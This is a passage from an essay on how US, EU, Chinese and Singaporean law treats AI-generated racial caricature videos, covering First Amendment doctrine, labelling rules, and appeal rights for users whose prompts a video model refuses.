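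The Supreme Court could recognise a new exception to First Amendment protection, but it looks for a long tradition of restricting that kind of speech. It refused to create an exception for depictions of animal cruelty in 2010 and for violent video games sold to children in 2011. A state might cite film censorship as such a tradition, including the bans on *The Birth of a Nation* in Ohio and Kansas. That argument looks weak, because those bans depended on a 1915 ruling that the Court later abandoned, and most states let the film play.

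Showing that a video is false would not be enough either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that speech does not lose its protection just because it is false. The fake food-stamp videos of 2025 were demeaning, but they concerned a public controversy and named nobody. Mei concludes that the First Amendment protects clips of this kind.

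Some legal scholars want free speech law to make an exception for hate speech. Jeremy Waldron argues that hate speech marks members of a group as unworthy of equal citizenship, and Mari Matsuda argues that it leads victims to leave their jobs, schools and neighbourhoods. Mei takes these harms seriously but notes that the arguments have not changed the law.

### Is a generated clip speech at all?

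Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers what an AI system produces. The first ruling came in May 2025, in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old Florida boy. The judge let most of the claims proceed and declined to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, and that the case settled before any court went further.

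The case for protecting AI output as speech does not require machines to have rights. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases it on two existing doctrines. Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and companies have a right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court confirmed for social platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). On this view, a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails. Mei adds that people write the prompts. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) in the Character.AI case that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may provide.

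Mei cites sceptics including Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik, who doubt that AI outputs are expressive acts, and Amanda Peters, who argues that an AI editor does not serve the values behind the First Amendment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* finds that the law has no clear account of who is speaking when AI generates something. It also cites Jennifer Petersen's research showing that each new medium since silent film has changed what legally counts as speech. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that protection may cover some outputs but not all.

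FIRE's warning has a precedent in film. In 1915 the Supreme Court treated film exhibition as a business rather than speech, and for the next 37 years free speech protections did not restrain censorship boards. If courts now decided that AI output was not speech, a state could create a licensing board for video models with a standard as vague as Ohio's "harmless".

How courts treat a model's raw output matters less for video than the argument suggests, because someone who posts a clip is speaking through it, much as a director speaks through a film that other people shot. A law against posting racist clips would therefore be subject to the First Amendment regardless.

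Whether anyone chose the content matters more for laws aimed at the model itself. If a model adds dozing men in sombreros to a Mexico City market, the user did not choose them, and the developer will probably deny choosing them too. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned in *Moody* whether a company that leaves moderation to an AI tool has made an expressive choice. A law requiring companies to test for default stereotypes and publish the results would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on requested caricature, though companies could still object that it compels speech.

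### What narrower American laws reach

The laws most likely to survive legal challenges protect identifiable people. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of the victim's request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (Munshi, 2025) reports that 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes by September 2025. Virginia, whose censors once cut Oscar Micheaux's films, was the first state to make faked intimate images a crime.

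Mei doubts that these laws would survive a court challenge when AI made the image. Courts upheld the older laws on "revenge porn" because they protected private pictures, whereas a fake usually starts from photographs the victim had made public. The doubt is reasonable when the image shows no real person. But the courts were also concerned about severe emotional distress, which a convincing fake of a real person can cause too, so laws limited to identifiable people will probably survive.

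Likeness laws give people some control over how others use their faces and voices, especially in advertising. Tennessee extended its law to imitated voices in 2024. Such a law might help a man whose face appeared on a minstrel figure in an advertisement, but not women a model had invented.

Fraud law could apply to someone who used a fake food-stamp video to collect donations, but not to someone who posted it to mock people. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that to punish someone for a threat, a state must show that the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat. A generated lynching scene sent to a specific Black family could qualify as a threat, but the same scene posted in a public feed probably would not.

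A state also can't easily get round these limits by letting people sue each other. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* explains that, since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a court that awards damages for speech is using state power. A right to sue over racist clips would therefore face the same test as a criminal ban. Lyons (2026) accepts in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that courts can still punish AI output that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as demonstrably false statements.

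States have also lost cases that did not involve race. Munshi reports that a federal judge struck down a California law on political deepfakes during elections. A duty to disclose a plain fact is easier to defend than a ban, and another California law, passed in 2024, imposes such a duty. It requires large AI companies to put a hidden record of origin in their images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The state later set the law's start date for 2 August 2026.

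### Labels and illegal hatred in the European Union

The EU AI Act's two labelling rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide a video model must mark its output in a form that machines can detect, and people who use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market extra time to add the machine-readable marks, but that extension ended on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a company that breaks the marking rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

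The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the labelling rules count invented people and events as deepfakes, as well as copies of real people, if they could plausibly exist and viewers might take them for real. A political consultant who used fake food-stamp videos in a campaign would therefore have to label them. The duty covers only professional use, so someone who posted them for fun would be exempt.

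Animal caricatures also do not need a visible label. The Commission says a video of talking mice arguing about cheese is not a deepfake because it misleads nobody. By that reasoning, the clips that used monkeys to represent Black people would not have needed a visible label, though the model's provider would still have to give them a machine-readable mark. Satire and fiction need only a discreet disclosure if the audience can easily recognize them as such. A work that is both creative and informative is treated as informative, so a documentary with a generated lynching scene would normally need the full label.

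A label does not make illegal material legal. EU countries must criminalize public incitement to hatred against a racial or ethnic group, including through pictures. Germany also criminalizes attacks on human dignity through insult or malicious contempt for such a group, if they could disturb the public peace. The German law is the nearest modern equivalent of the Illinois law of 1917. A clip calling for violence against such a group would be illegal across the EU, but one showing a stereotype such as the minstrel thief or the devoted servant might well be legal in most countries.

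The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, turns these national rules into duties for companies. Anyone may report illegal material to the service that hosts it, which must then decide what to do. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. The Commission expects machine-readable marks to help these platforms find AI-generated material.

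The 2026 amendment also added the EU's one new ban on what generators may produce, and the ban is narrow. Since 2 December, nobody may put on the market an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably produces such material without significant technical changes if it lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators listed possible safeguards, such as cleaning training data, filtering output and acting on reports of misuse, which a company could also apply to caricature. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

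Legislators defended this ban as a justified limit on free expression partly because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible" bodies. A ban on racial caricature would have to drop the requirements that depictions be realistic and show identifiable people, since caricature exaggerates and usually shows nobody in particular. It would also have to define "demeaning", which is much harder than listing body parts as this ban does.

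The EU does not require companies to correct default stereotypes in ordinary video models. The amendment lets them process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct serious biases, but explicitly does not require them to.

### China and Singapore

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require the most, as written. Providers must not generate content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, and they must take steps to prevent ethnic discrimination when choosing training data and designing their systems. The second duty could cover a model's default stereotypes. Since 1 September 2025, services have also had to add visible labels and hidden records to AI-generated content, and platforms must check for those records and flag clips they suspect are artificial.

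Officials also use their power over video for other purposes. In December 2024, China's broadcasting regulator told platforms to remove short videos that used AI to alter classic films and television dramas. It objected to the damage to the classics, not to how the clips portrayed any group. The 2023 rules also forbid content that undermines national unity, so a generated film about discrimination against Uyghurs would be more likely to be censored than a caricature of a foreigner. As in Virginia, the officials who enforce a rule against ethnic hatred decide which insults it covers. China's state television broadcast a comedy sketch with an actress in blackface during its 2018 New Year gala.

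Singapore's Maintenance of Racial Harmony Act, which parliament passed in February 2025, lets the home affairs minister order a person to stop spreading material that threatens racial harmony. The order takes effect at once. The person can then put their case to a presidential council, and the president makes the final decision. Brennan's rules in the *Freedman* case would not allow this sequence, because they required officials to go to court quickly and prove their case.

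Even this law may not settle the question of caricature. In *Harmless fun?*, an opinion article, Xing and Tio (2025), researchers at the National University of Singapore, write that subtler stereotypes and AI-generated caricatures are still a "grey area" under Singapore's laws. They cite the American videos of Black women complaining about benefits, and put much of their hope in education and contact between groups.

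### A refused prompt and the Freedman safeguards

Munshi notes that the First Amendment restrains governments, so OpenAI was probably free to decide what Sora could make. A user whose documentary scene a filter refuses therefore has no constitutional claim. But a company could adopt much of what Brennan required of Maryland's censors:

1. **Burden of proof.** The censor had to prove that a film was unprotected. A refused user often has to guess what went wrong. A company could name the rule and the part of the prompt or clip that triggered it, and allow the clip when a reviewer could not decide. Detailed reasons would also teach people how to evade the filter, so they suit a disputed satire better than a request for sexual images of children.
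2. **A short deadline.** A filter decides in seconds, which is faster than any board. The delay comes when a person has to correct it. In the earlier example of a service that blocked 409,000 clips a day, suppose that users appealed against one block in a hundred and each appeal took five minutes. About 43 reviewers could handle them.
3. **Preserving the status quo.** Brennan allowed only a brief restraint before a court decided. If an output filter has stopped a finished clip, the company could keep a copy for the reviewer, or let the user watch it but not download it during the appeal. When a prompt filter refuses a request, there is no clip to keep.
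4. **A prompt decision by a judge.** No court hears these disputes, but an outside panel could. Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts. A panel for video models would need members who could recognise both a caricature and a satire of one.

A company could also publish how often appeals succeed, since a record of that kind counted against Maryland's board.

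A law could make some of this compulsory, but American courts might object. In 2021, Florida required large platforms to give a "thorough rationale" within seven days of removing or hiding a user's post, and Texas required an appeal process. Mei argues that such duties interfere with editorial judgment. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that Florida's explanation requirement was too burdensome, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2024 without settling the question. A law that only required companies to name the rule they applied and consider an appeal would be more likely to survive a challenge. Requiring a company to make the clip would be much harder to defend, since that would force it to produce expression it rejects.

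Existing rights mostly protect people whose posts a platform has removed. In the EU, a platform must explain a removal and give the user at least six months to complain for free, and it may not decide the complaint by automation alone. The user can then go to a certified independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform, or to court. Legislators wrote these rules for services that host and spread users' posts, so the rules probably don't cover a refused prompt.

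| | User whose prompt a company refuses | User whose clip a platform removes | People demeaned as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Whatever the company offers | Mostly whatever the platform offers | No general right to a decision |
| European Union | No clear right to appeal | Reasons, complaint, outside body, court | Anyone may report illegal content |
| China | Company must provide an appeal channel | Complaint to the company or authorities | Complaint to the company or authorities |
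| Singapore | Whatever the company offers | Council reviews a minister's order | Minister may act for the group |

### Who may complain for a group?

In the United States, a named victim of an intimate deepfake can demand its removal, but the Black women whom the food-stamp clips demean as a group have no such right. In 2022, after a white gunman killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket, New York passed a modest law requiring social networks to let users report "hateful conduct" and to have a policy for responding. The law did not require them to remove anything, but a federal judge still blocked it the following year. Mei compares the law to making a company affirm the state's moral judgment.

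In the EU, people can report a clip they don't appear in, and if the platform rejects the report, they can use the same complaint system as someone whose post it removed. National regulators can also name expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first. All this depends on the clip being illegal. The AI Act separately lets individuals and organisations report suspected breaches through an online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They could report a company for failing to mark its videos, but the Act has no rule against racial caricature.

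The best argument for a group right is that some harms can be seen only at the level of the group. One video of a Black woman shouting about benefits may be ordinary fiction. Showing that a model produces this stereotype by default takes hundreds of clips from neutral prompts, which no single viewer or depicted person is in a position to collect. A recognised right could also help groups that have no government or famous estate to act for them.

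But organised groups can misuse complaints, as the Anglo-Saxon Clubs in Virginia and some Mexican consuls did. If "any racial group" had a right to complain, white segregationists would have it too, and could report a lynching documentary as an attack on white people. In the *Miracle* case, the Supreme Court similarly worried that censors would follow the loudest groups.

Members of the same group disagree with one another, as Black Chicagoans did over *Within Our Gates*. A company that recognised a single organisation as speaking for Black Americans would hear only one opinion. An accredited group might also grow close to the company that consulted it, especially if the company paid the group's costs.

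These dangers are greatest when a complaint leads directly to removal. They are smaller if a complaint only obliges the company to investigate and publish an answer, and if the maker of a disputed clip can reply. The company could accept evidence from any member of a group and test the model with prompts its critics propose. Segregationists could still file complaints, but they would have to show a pattern in the model's output, and a documentary's maker could explain the film before anyone blocked it.
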